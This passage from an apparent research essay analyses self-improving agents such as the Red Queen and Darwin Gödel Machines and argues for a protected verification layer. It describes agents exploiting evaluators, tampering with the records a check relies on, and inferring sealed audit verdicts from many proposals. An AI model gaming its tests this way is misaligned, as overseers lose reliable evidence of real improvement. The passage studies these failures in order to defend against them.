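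The evaluator does not change within an epoch, so each agent has a fixed chance of success on each task. This makes scores from the same epoch comparable, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's theorem still applies if its other assumptions hold. But the theorem does not require the evaluator to be accurate, so even a reviewer that accepted every paper would meet the requirement of a fixed evaluator.

Between epochs, the guarantee covers only the evaluator's score on the anchor, which Iacob and colleagues call Q. If the system tests every candidate evaluator on the whole anchor, each replacement raises Q. An anchor of 100 equally weighted examples therefore allows at most 100 replacements. If the system only estimates Q, with an error of at most η, the guarantee is weaker:

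Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With an error of one percentage point, a replacement could lower Q by up to two points. If the system makes fresh estimates each time, the bound allows Q to fall by up to 20 points over ten replacements. Feng and colleagues studied the same kind of slow decline in medical models.

The system can also change what it rewards in an evaluator, which loosens the bound further. In the paper-writing experiment, the reviewer from the fixed-criterion search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To counter such bias, the evolving system collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at about the same rate, but it was 80% accurate on held-out papers, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same run. Equal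 acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which these results do not establish.

The theory does not guarantee that the paper-writing agents improve from epoch to epoch. The best writer of the fifth epoch is the one the fifth reviewer prefers, and its score is not comparable with a score from the first reviewer. Programming agents are easier to compare across epochs because the benchmark's tests score them in every epoch.

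A high score on the anchor is also weak evidence of how well a reviewer will handle unfamiliar cases. A reviewer may judge the anchor's papers well and still make mistakes on papers from an agent that searches for whatever the reviewer accepts. Iacob and colleagues concede that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased. A good anchor prevents such drift but limits evaluators to the judgements it already contains.

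### The argument for a protected verification layer

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is compatible with the view that the agent must not be allowed to change the verification layer. Its evaluators can change, but the anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators stay fixed, so the protected layer is one level higher than in a system with a fixed evaluator.

The case for such a layer is that passing a test supports a change only if a worse change would probably have failed. Once an agent can pass without becoming better, a pass is no longer evidence of improvement, however accurate the test was before.

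The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* may replace even its own proof searcher, but only if it has a proof that covers the replacement's later effects. A good score on labelled examples is much weaker support for adopting a new evaluator, because it covers only those examples.

Blocking edits to the evaluator is not enough. The sealed audit in the Atari experiment also hid its games and scores from the model, gave it only a verdict, and kept the old program if the new one failed. The Darwin Gödel Machine case shows that the agent also must not control the records the check relies on.

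An agent that sees only the verdicts could still learn up to 1,000 bits about a fixed audit from 1,000 proposals. It might then predict the verdicts, as the self-consulting candidate does in Moser and colleagues' proof. A protected layer therefore also needs fresh test material, which Wu and colleagues require alongside their error budget.

Protecting the layer only has to stop the agent from changing it on its own authority. People can still correct the tests, add harder tasks or replace the anchor. If nobody could change the layer, mistakes like the faulty SWE-bench tests that OpenAI found would stay in it.

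### Whether a weak independent test beats a strong one

A bolder claim is that an independent weak oracle is worth more than a strong one the agent can influence. This depends on how often the agent uses its influence. In an invented example, 10% of proposed changes are improvements. The strong oracle normally accepts 95% of improvements and 5% of other changes, while the weak one accepts 70% and 30%. Some of the bad changes exploit the strong oracle and always pass it, but none can exploit the weak one. The table gives the percentage of accepted changes that are real improvements:

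| Bad changes that exploit the strong oracle | Strong oracle alone | Weak oracle alone | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 21% | 83% |
| 20% | 31% | 21% | 51% |
| 50% | 17% | 21% | 32% |
| 80% | 12% | 21% | 23% |

The weak oracle is better only if more than about 38% of bad changes exploit the strong one. Requiring both to accept gives the best result in every row, if their errors are unrelated, but it blocks a third of the improvements. Exploitation may also become more common during a search, because the search builds on changes that score well.

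The Atari experiment provides some evidence on influence. The researchers ran the same audit with its scores revealed, so the oracle was equally strong but the model could learn more about it. Five of the six models had higher final scores with the sealed version, and the other scored the same with both. With only three runs per condition, many of these differences could be luck. The experiment also did not compare a weak sealed audit with a strong exposed one, which is the comparison the claim makes.

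A better experiment would vary the audit's strength and the agent's influence over it separately. Researchers could give the same agent audits of 5, 20 or 100 tasks. For each size, they could let it see only verdicts, see scores, read the tasks or edit them. Every run would allow the same number of proposals and the same ability to restore old versions, and researchers would test the final agent on a large set of fresh tasks.

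If agents with the small sealed audit ended up better than agents that could read or edit the large one, the claim would hold for that kind of agent. If the large audit produced better agents, its greater accuracy would have outweighed the cheating. Longer runs would show whether the result changes as the agent learns more about the audit.

The experiment would need roughly 50 runs per condition to detect a five-point difference, judging from the spread of GPT-5.5's three Breakout runs with the sealed audit. Detecting a 1.5-point difference, the gap between the sealed audit and the gate based on the model's own tests, would take more than 500.
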